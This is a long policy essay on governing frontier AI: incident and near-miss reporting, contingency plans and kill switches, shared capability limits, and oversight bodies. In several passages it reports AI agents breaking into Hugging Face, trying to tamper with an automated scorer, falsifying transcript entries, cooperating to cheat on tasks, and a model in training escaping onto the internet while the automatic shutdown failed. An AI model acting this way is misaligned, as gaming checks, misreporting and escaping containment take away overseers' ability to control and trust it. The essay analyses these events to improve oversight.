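Despite these limits, the investigation added to OpenAI's account and challenged part of it. OpenAI had first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. The investigators found that the agents seemed more interested in how the automated scorer worked, because they thought it would reject correct answers obtained by cheating. This matters for prevention because protecting the answers better would not stop agents from tampering with the scoring. The investigators also found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all small-scale and apparently experimental. Monitors that rely on such records could miss a more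 determined attempt.

The investigators admit they were aware that if they were too harsh, companies might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They stand by their conclusions but say this concern affected some drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have much less reason to worry about this. The European Commission can interview company staff in its own investigations (Fortune, 2026), but it would still need people who can interpret the evidence.

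### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The takeover of OpenAI's server in late June was one, at least for people outside the company. Probably none of the three reporting rules required OpenAI to tell a public body about it. Under the Code of Practice, a near miss can be a reason for a developer to reassess its safety framework. But the Code's reporting rules mention near misses only as something to include in a report on a serious incident if they seem connected to it.

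If OpenAI had been required to report the takeover after discovering it on 5 July, the AI Office could have asked why the tests were restarting on 7 July, four days before the break-in. The office might not have asked in time. But someone would have had to explain in the report what the agents had been doing, which the company's leaders did not yet understand.

METR wants companies to log cases in which agents violate their developers' intentions and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of such cases across the major companies in its early 2026 risk report. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much can be learned from an event, so that it covered unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and failed safeguards even when nobody had been harmed.

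A duty this broad could swamp a regulator with trivial reports. It could also discourage employees from writing problems down, if each note can lead to a fine or a lawsuit. Both risks have long been familiar in aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

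The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send it confidential accounts of near misses and mistakes. The system is run by NASA rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to the system within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. Airlines and other operators must report accidents separately to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them.

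The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so a large volume is manageable if specialists sort it. There are also few frontier developers, and they could report related events together. The July incident involved more than a thousand agents but would have needed only one report. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief initial notice followed by a fuller report, with less urgent events grouped into periodic summaries. Concern about too many reports is therefore a good reason to keep most of them short, but it doesn't justify waiting until someone is hurt.

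Aviation gives more support to the worry about candour, since it protects people who report near misses. But that protection would be harder to reproduce for AI. Removing a pilot's name hides one person among hundreds of thousands, but readers could often guess which of a handful of developers had reported an escaped model. Pilots also report their own mistakes as individuals, whereas a duty on developers would fall on companies, which worry about lawsuits, customers and investors. A regulator's promise would protect a company only from the regulator.

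Combining the two approaches seems best. Developers would have to report any escape from a test environment and any takeover of their internal systems, while employees could report lesser problems in confidence to a body that doesn't impose fines. The EU has taken a small step towards encouraging candour by stating in its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this will hold in practice.

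### Whistleblowers and complaints

A company reports an incident only if it notices the incident and decides to disclose it. Employees may know much earlier, and the EU now gives them a confidential way to tell the AI Office about possible violations. Anyone can also complain to the Commission about a suspected breach that falls under the AI Office's authority, and companies that build products on a model can complain to it if the model's developer fails in its duties towards them.

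In California, SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who raise safety concerns with the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. The law covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they must reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law or is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk.

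An engineer who found the agents' message board while repairing a server might meet neither condition. The state's general whistleblower law would still protect a report of illegal conduct, but what the engineer saw may not have been illegal. A narrow definition of a reportable incident can therefore also leave employees who report an incident with less protection.

### Sharing what an incident teaches

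When someone discovers a software flaw, it is usually clear whom to tell. OpenAI notified JFrog, the maker of the server software, on 6 July, and later helped it test fixes that could protect other customers. OpenAI had no comparable place to report that agents were cooperating to cheat on their tasks, although other developers were running similar tests at the time.

Incident databases could help fill this gap. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects public accounts of harm from AI, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks incidents in the news. Researchers can use both to look for patterns across companies, and signatories to the EU's Code are expected to consult such sources when looking for incidents involving their own models. But the databases depend largely on events that are already public. Anthropic and Meta could not have learned from them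 what OpenAI's staff saw in June, because OpenAI did not disclose it until August.

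## Planning for the failure of safeguards

An incident report helps others learn from a failure, but someone first has to stop the harm. A contingency plan sets out in advance which events require action, who decides, and what the developer will switch off. Without a plan, staff have to settle these questions during the emergency, with little information, and a pause may disrupt an expensive training run or a product that customers rely on.

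### What a plan contains

A plan starts with triggers, which staff should be able to recognise without debate. They can check the logs to see whether an agent in a closed test has contacted an outside server, but they could argue for hours over whether a model "seems dangerous".

The plan names a decision-maker and a deputy for each trigger. It makes sense to let the person on duty stop a run alone but require a senior manager's approval to restart it, because stopping unnecessarily usually does less harm than stopping too late.

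The EU's Code of Practice spreads these elements over several measures. Under the Safety and Security chapter by Samwald and colleagues, the executives who run research or products would normally also manage the response to serious incidents. They can act quickly, but a stop would interrupt their own work. A developer must also state in its framework whether and how governments or other outsiders have a say in its decision to proceed with a model, though it may answer that they have none.

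The plan then lists the technical options, each of which leaves something behind.

| Option | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a feature, such as web access | One route to harm | Other routes |
| Suspend access for some or all customers | New use through the developer's servers | Harm already done; copies of the weights elsewhere |
| Roll back to an earlier model | Use of the new abilities | Dangers that the earlier model shares |
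| Halt training | Further gains in ability | The partly trained model, which may still be running |
| Halt internal use | New actions by the company's own agents | Changes the agents have already made to code or systems |

A plan also needs the names of government officials who can receive secret information at any hour. Rehearsals show whether those officials answer and whether the shutdown command works. Staff have to shut down a real system during the rehearsal, because talking through the plan won't reveal a faulty command.

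### A dangerous ability found before release

A developer has the most options at this stage. It can delay the release, remove the ability, limit who gets access or delete the model. It can't recover stolen weights or erase its researchers' knowledge of how they built the model.

Developers' frameworks contain stop conditions in case safeguards fail. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. A company therefore need not stop a model with a dangerous ability if it considers its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, required the company to halt further development at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level.

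OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers. The release may have been reasonable, but it shows how much a stop condition depends on the developer's own view of its safeguards.

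The Code also leaves this judgement to the developer, but signatories must take measures before proceeding if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They withheld their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

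Deleting the models would not undo such a discovery, because the weaknesses have always existed and someone else could still find them. The remedy is to replace the affected cryptography with newer standards that rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to finish switching their own systems in several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

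The companies' response seems to have been orderly, but the public warnings were not. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) call the rollout "chaotic" in *The world is not ending*. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) warned of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

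Both notices could be true if the danger is serious but some way off. Readers had to work that out for themselves. Investors reacted before they had done so, and Bitcoin plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. By 5 December, a US official had told Axios that "people don't need to hoard food".

A plan agreed beforehand could have settled who would speak first and defined words such as "significant" and "immediate". The companies and the government could then have issued their coordinated statements on 2 December instead of three days later. The plan could also have named the foreign governments and standards bodies that would receive the details, since people everywhere rely on the same cryptography.

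Some of the confusion had other causes. Rumours were already circulating that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with implications for encryption. Two days before the warnings, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on some of the newer cryptography, unrelated to the secret findings. Better coordination with the government would not have prevented the rumours, though Anthropic could have delayed its paper.

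Deciding how long to keep the details secret is harder. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two other attacks, neither of which affected any system in use. Secrecy makes more sense when attackers could exploit a finding, but it also leaves users unsure whether they are exposed. The companies have not said, for instance, whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures. A plan could delay publication until a condition is met, such as the most critical systems having completed the switch.

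### Serious misuse after release

If criminals get past a model's filters and use it to attack hospitals, the developer can close their accounts and block the method they used. If the developer doesn't know how they got through, it may have to suspend the model's cyber functions for everyone, including defenders who use them to find flaws. Rolling back to an earlier model is less disruptive, provided the developer has kept that model ready and it can't do the same harm.

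None of these steps recovers stolen data or deletes attack code that the criminals have saved. Suspension can also cause harm if a hospital or bank depends on the model. The plan should therefore list such customers and include a way for them to keep working, such as switching to another company's model.

The developer loses almost all of these options once it publishes the weights. It can stop distributing them and ask websites to remove them, but it can't control the copies people have already downloaded, and those people can remove the safeguards. The Code's duty to protect the weights from theft also ends when they become public.

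The developer of an open model therefore makes its last useful decision before release. The Code mentions staged access as one possible safeguard. The developer first serves the model from its own computers, watches how people use it, and only later considers publishing the weights. This is slower, but it lets the developer discover some kinds of misuse while it can still withdraw the model.

For open models, the rest of the plan has to focus on protecting potential targets, for example by fixing vulnerable software and warning hospitals. Developers that keep their weights secret need these preparations too. In an essay on AI policy, OpenAI says it expects open models to get closer to today's frontier, so an ability that one company restricts may later be available to anyone.

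### A model outside its operator's control

In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face hack, an OpenAI model in training found a way onto the internet through a loophole in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Monitoring software flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and OpenAI had to stop the model, which ran for about two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

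GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on UK AISI's simulated company network took little more than five hours, so an agent of similar ability could have got through much of a similar network during the delay. OpenAI had already strengthened its security in response to the July incident before this failure, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the improvements proved insufficient.

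*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that American lawmakers were already pushing for AI "kill switches". OpenAI had an automatic switch, but it didn't work when it was needed. A law requiring companies to install one would do little unless it also required regular tests and a second, independent way to stop the model, such as having staff cut the network connection, cancel the agent's passwords or turn off the machines.

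A developer that stops an agent in time can restore its own systems from backups and go back to an earlier version of the model. But it can't retrieve messages the agent has sent or data the agent has copied to other people's computers. If a model copied its weights to an outside machine, shutting down the original would not stop the copy, and the developer would need help from whoever ran that machine.

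Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a more extreme possibility in which "self-sovereign" agents earn money and buy their own computing power (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). No such agent is known to exist, but cloud and payment companies would be among the first able to act against one, so a national plan should include them.

### Who can order what

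Most of the power to stop a model lies with the developer.

| Who | What they can order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff on duty | A pause in a test or training run, if company rules allow it | They can't reach copies outside the company |
| Developer's executives | Any of the technical options | They answer for the commercial cost of stopping |
| Developer's board | A change in the executives' decision | It relies on what managers tell it |
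| Businesses that build on the model | The shutdown of their own product | They have no control over other uses |
| European Commission | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | It can't retrieve downloaded weights |

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only after a Commission evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The article does not require an evaluation before these stronger measures, only that they be "necessary and appropriate", although a court would probably expect strong evidence for them.

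The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that refuses one risks a fine. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers. The dialogue is optional, so the Commission could skip it in an emergency. Even so, Article 93 is better suited to a dangerous product that stays on the market for weeks than to an agent that escapes for two hours, because only the developer can act that fast.

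Six AI companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord may be useful for coordination, since the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, invoked it during the cryptography disclosure, but because it is voluntary, it gives no official the power to order a shutdown.

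Governments have started to include AI in their emergency planning. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federal agencies to add AI to their cyber incident playbooks, and China's national emergency plan, revised the same year, lists AI safety among the risks it covers. Neither step settles who would stop a particular model. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

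### Whether a company will stop while its rivals continue

A stop condition is useful only if companies obey it, and competition gives them a reason not to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by continuing whether or not the others stop.

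Anthropic's experience supports this objection. In its original 2023 policy, the company committed to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker commitment, partly because it thought pausing alone would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on.

OpenAI paused training after both the July and the September incidents without waiting for its competitors, which is evidence against this objection. But both pauses followed visible failures, and OpenAI intended to resume. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long halt in development than against an emergency stop, and competition is not a reasonable excuse for refusing to interrupt a single run after an agent has escaped.

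### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that companies keep building smarter AI but agree on limits to how capable it may become relative to people. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. If every company accepted the same limits, careful companies would no longer fall behind by observing them.

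As a measure of capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pre-training and before post-training. Suppose the model gives probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> to the token that actually comes next at position *i* of a text with *N* tokens. Its loss is the average

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

and its perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>. Lower values mean better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its own private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and 0.76 corresponds to 47%. Small differences in loss can therefore accompany very large differences in ability, and a limit would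 have to be precise.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published these figures on 22 November. He acknowledged that they would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He proposed that companies not cross the first limit until their ability to monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

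Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. But he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so their figures aren't comparable.

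Kaplan's clearest example is a pair of older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on an index of capabilities and o1 scores 142.5. The difference arose after pre-training. A cap on loss would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that this may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for cheating if the scorer doesn't notice, which is one reason to take the warning seriously.

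In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading closed models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers reliably, because companies under a cap would put more effort into other kinds of training.

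Halving the speed would still give safety researchers more time, but it would not cap capability. A better limit would combine loss with tests of the finished model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests other things to track, including how much AI research AI systems do and how well people oversee AI agents.

The proposal has larger gaps than the choice of measure. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as an elaborate way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is harsh, given that Pachocki links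 the first limit to monitoring, but it is fair until someone proposes a specific number for that limit.

Without outside checks, the prisoner's dilemma would remain, because each company would suspect the others of secretly exceeding the limit. Kaplan suggests that evaluators embedded in the companies could help. They could compare training records with the reported figures and run the same test on every company's models.

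An agreement among American companies would also leave out developers elsewhere. OpenAI has separately proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, according to The Decoder. Until such an organisation exists, the American companies could keep to shared limits with little competitive disadvantage while developers elsewhere were well behind, but the pressure to abandon those limits would grow as the others caught up.

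## Public oversight bodies

If AI companies agreed on shared limits, someone would have to check that they complied. Private evaluators could do much of the checking, but usually only a public body can have the legal power to demand evidence from a company or order it to stop. The EU, Britain and the United States each have a government body that works on frontier models. The EU's AI Office has strong powers but few specialists. UK AISI has a reputation for expertise but needs developers' consent to test their models. The American body, CAISI, also needs developers' consent and has far less money.

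### What makes an oversight body effective

A body's mandate matters most when two of its goals conflict. The US Atomic Energy Commission used to promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics thought it neglected safety, so Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The AI Office has a similar double mandate. The European Commission's *European AI Office* describes it as enforcing the rules for general-purpose models while encouraging businesses and public services to adopt AI. Separate units within the office do the two jobs.

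An overseer needs powers to obtain documents, test models and enter a company's premises, so that it does not have to rely on what the developer chooses to reveal. It also needs the power to restrict a model, to act on the dangers it finds. These powers should cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the prototype responsible for most of the Hugging Face hack.

It is expensive to hire people who can tell when a developer's explanation is wrong. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax to pay, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn over a million dollars. Keeping experts is also hard. In Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026), Chris Canal, head of the evaluation firm EquiStamp, who has worked with the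 British government, said that several times an official he was working with had left for OpenAI with two weeks' notice or less.

Ministers can cut an oversight body's annual budget after an unwelcome finding. A levy on developers would be a steadier source of funding, and if the law set the amount, a company could not withhold payment after a bad inspection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its money from fees on the companies it regulates.

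Fixed terms for leaders also protect an oversight body from political pressure. But complete independence would be undesirable, because withdrawing a widely used model affects millions of people, and voters should be able to hold someone responsible for that decision. A sensible compromise is for elected politicians to set the body's aims and leave findings about particular models to its staff.

A public oversight body must keep trade secrets and methods of attack confidential. But if it publishes nothing, the public can't tell whether it found no problems or withheld the ones it found.

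| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Part of the European Commission | Government institute | Part of the Commerce Department |
| Main work | Enforces rules for general-purpose models; promotes the use of AI | Tests models and studies safeguards | Tests models; helps develop voluntary standards |
| Access to models | Can compel it since August 2026 | By agreement | By agreement |
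| Power to stop a model | Within the EU market | None | None |
| Resources | Over 140 staff, about 40 of them in the AI safety unit | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Publication | News of its work; developers' reports stay confidential | Publishes many test results | Has stopped publishing its research |

### The AI Office's staff and leadership

Reports differ on how many specialists the Office has. In late July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had already told the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European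 Commission’s AI Office*). Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

The 38 are probably much the same people as the existing safety staff. Adding 38 new staff would have roughly doubled the unit, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report from late September that still put it at about 40. The Code of Practice's drafters expected its safety duties to apply to about 5 to 15 providers, which would leave roughly three to eight specialists for each.

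The Office also lacked technical leadership for its first year and a half. Its safety unit got its first head, Matthieu Delescluse, in December 2025, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). His background is in digital policy.

The post of lead scientific adviser stayed empty even longer. Applications closed in December 2024, but the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* dates the appointment to around the start of enforcement. Abate is a professor who studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random. Kroet reported from the job advertisement that the adviser leads the Office's scientific work on general-purpose models and concentrates on testing. The Office therefore had no one in this role while it was preparing to enforce the rules.

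Another weakness is the Office's limited political independence. It is part of the Commission, which also wants AI investment and has to deal with a US president irritated by European fines on American companies. According to the New York Times report, the commissioners had not decided by late September whether to tighten regulation, partly because they feared the cost if other countries didn't follow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. The Office has nevertheless questioned two large American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, about their incidents.

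### The Scientific Panel

The panel gives the Office expertise that it could not easily hire. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most work at universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës is the vice-chair.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for selecting the panel. Candidates answer a public call and must have relevant, up-to-date expertise. Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have between one and three nationals on the panel if enough qualified people apply. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. The Commission's list of members shows that 49 of the 60 do, one more than the minimum. The quotas help each of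 these countries get a place on the panel, but they leave at most 12 places for people from elsewhere, including the United States and China, where most frontier models are built.

Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must declare their interests publicly. Evaluators that rely on developers for access can still be members. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, and METR's Hjalmar Wijk, who helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, are both members. Few people have comparable experience, so excluding such evaluators would leave the body short of expertise. But they should not advise on the Office's criteria for outside evaluators, since those criteria would apply to their own organisations. The Commission can assign such tasks to other members.

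On 5 November the Commission's list still included Abate. Unless the list was out of date, Abate was both the Office's scientific adviser and a member of the independent body that is supposed to warn the Office.

### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is the panel's formal warning to the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The procedure has five steps:

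1. Members prepare a reasoned alert, if they wish on their own initiative.
2. A majority of the panel votes for it, which means at least 31 members when all 60 seats are filled.
3. The panel sends the alert to the Office through a secure channel.
4. The Office decides within two weeks whether to request information, evaluate the model or seek corrective measures. If it decides against all of these, it closes the alert.
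5. Before acting, the Office informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. Three panel members then advise the Commission on the measures.

The Office can ask for more information, and the two weeks start only once the alert is complete. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within days of regaining access to the internet, so an alert would have come too late to stop them. Such an alert is better suited to a danger that develops over months, such as a model whose safeguards keep failing.

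Secrecy may also make alerts harder to issue. To obtain a developer's documents, the member in charge of a task needs the support of a third of the panel, and the Office can still refuse. If it agrees, only that member and two colleagues may see the documents. The panel's other 57 members could then have to vote on an alert without reading the main evidence for it.

Members are paid only for tasks the Office has requested, so any alert they prepared on their own initiative would be unpaid. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. Requiring the Office to publish a short explanation would make an inconvenient warning harder to ignore.

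As far as is known, the panel has only given advice so far. It held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October and then suggested questions for the Office to send to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. This inquiry is much broader than the one METR and Redwood Research could carry out at OpenAI, but its value will depend on whether the Office can check the answers.

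### UK AISI has expertise but no power to compel

UK AISI can work quickly when developers cooperate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarises an analysis by Farrell, who notes that the institute published tests of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities within six days. Farrell also says that the institute depends on developers' goodwill, and recommends combining British expertise with the EU's legal powers.

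The institute's agreements often include research as well as testing. Under its 2026 agreement with Microsoft, for instance, the two will study dangerous capabilities, how well safeguards work, and how conversational AI affects people in sensitive situations, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

Parliament has not given the institute a legal right to test models. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for access and of a power to stop dangerous AI among the gaps in British law. It also calls for attention to independent checks of safety claims and controls on internal use.

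If the institute had legal powers, companies that now share information freely might start sharing only what the law requires. Developers value the institute's tests, but they might report fewer problems to a body that could punish them. However, a voluntary system works least well with a company that has something to hide. A law could keep voluntary cooperation as the norm and let the institute demand access when a developer refuses. A separate regulator, rather than the institute, could impose fines.

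The institute is also close to ministers. In October it issued a package of security measures jointly with the Cabinet Office and other government bodies (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). This closeness is less of a problem for a research institute than it would be for a regulator ruling on a company the government wanted to attract.

Public bodies that test AI models can cause incidents themselves. The AI minister told Parliament in September that UK AISI was among the organisations that had reported agents taking consequential actions their operators did not intend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). If the institute gained legal powers, someone else would have to oversee its experiments.

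### CAISSI's agreements and its ties to the White House

In May 2026, the American centre, then still called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that it had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

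That is a substantial record for a voluntary programme. But the agreements do not let the centre block a release, and it has several jobs besides safety. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, assessing foreign models, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. If a test revealed a danger that strengthened the case for such regulation, this mandate would give the centre a reason to play the finding down.

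The centre has also been unstable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says officials hired and fired a director within days in April. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has also been its acting director since then. The centre's $10 million budget is about an eighth of UK AISI's. By August, Congress was asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed.

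Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry, while others think closer ties to the White House could bring it more influence and money. The AP report does not identify any finding that officials changed, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice a change while the centre publishes no assessments. Resuming publication would therefore do more to restore trust than a new assurance of independence.

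### A licensing agency

A licensing agency would require a developer to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Drug regulation is one precedent. A drug company must submit evidence that its product is safe and effective, and the regulator can refuse approval. Nuclear operators also need a licence, and regulators continue to inspect them after granting it.

The strongest argument for requiring a licence is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. At present, the AI Office may read a developer's safety report only after the public has the model. A licence would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate and prevent developers from gaining an advantage over rivals by skipping checks.

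The main weakness of requiring an agency to approve each model before release is that it is slow. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to complete a standard review of a new drug in about ten months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, so a review of that length could have delayed the older model until well after its successor was ready. An agency could instead license the developer, inspect its procedures regularly and review only models that pass a capability threshold. This would be faster, but it would rely more on the company following its procedures.

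Licensing also needs expertise that a new agency would struggle to build. An agency that can't assess the evidence itself may come to rely on the applicant. The US aviation regulator delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes then killed 346 people. Large developers could also press for requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. A licence needed only for release would not have applied to OpenAI's July prototype.

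### Resident supervisors

In October 2026, Hungary proposed a form of resident supervision for AI, similar to that used for large banks and nuclear plants. A Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts could take part in companies' development and testing of models, assess the risks, and slow or stop development if necessary (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, argues that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough.

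Resident supervisors would see internal models and could question staff while a problem was developing. Unlike METR's embedded evaluators, they would not need the company's permission to stay.

Placing six supervisors at each of five developers would take 30 people, about three-quarters of the current staff of the AI Office's safety unit. Most of these developers are in the United States, where EU officials have no automatic right to enter company premises. The EU could make access a condition of selling a model in Europe, but a company might delay its European release, or the US government might object.

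Supervisors who work on site may still fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve concluded that the supervisors had been too slow to force the bank to fix its problems. Supervisors at an AI company would therefore need deadlines after which an unresolved warning would automatically lead to restrictions.

### An industry standards body

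Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body before Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Such a body could start quickly because the companies have the experts, money and models, and it could revise a standard in weeks.

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It sends experienced staff from other plants to review each plant. Operators had a strong reason to take part, since another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. But they also had a public regulator that could shut a plant. An AI standards body in the United States would have no comparable authority behind it. President Trump has asked companies for "tremendous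 self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will monitor their promises.

The main danger is capture from the start, because the companies would write the standards they have to meet. They might choose tests they already pass. A developer that disliked a decision could leave, and a competitor that never joined would not be bound by the standards. Public authorities might also rely on such efforts instead of setting their own requirements. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", as The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026) reported.

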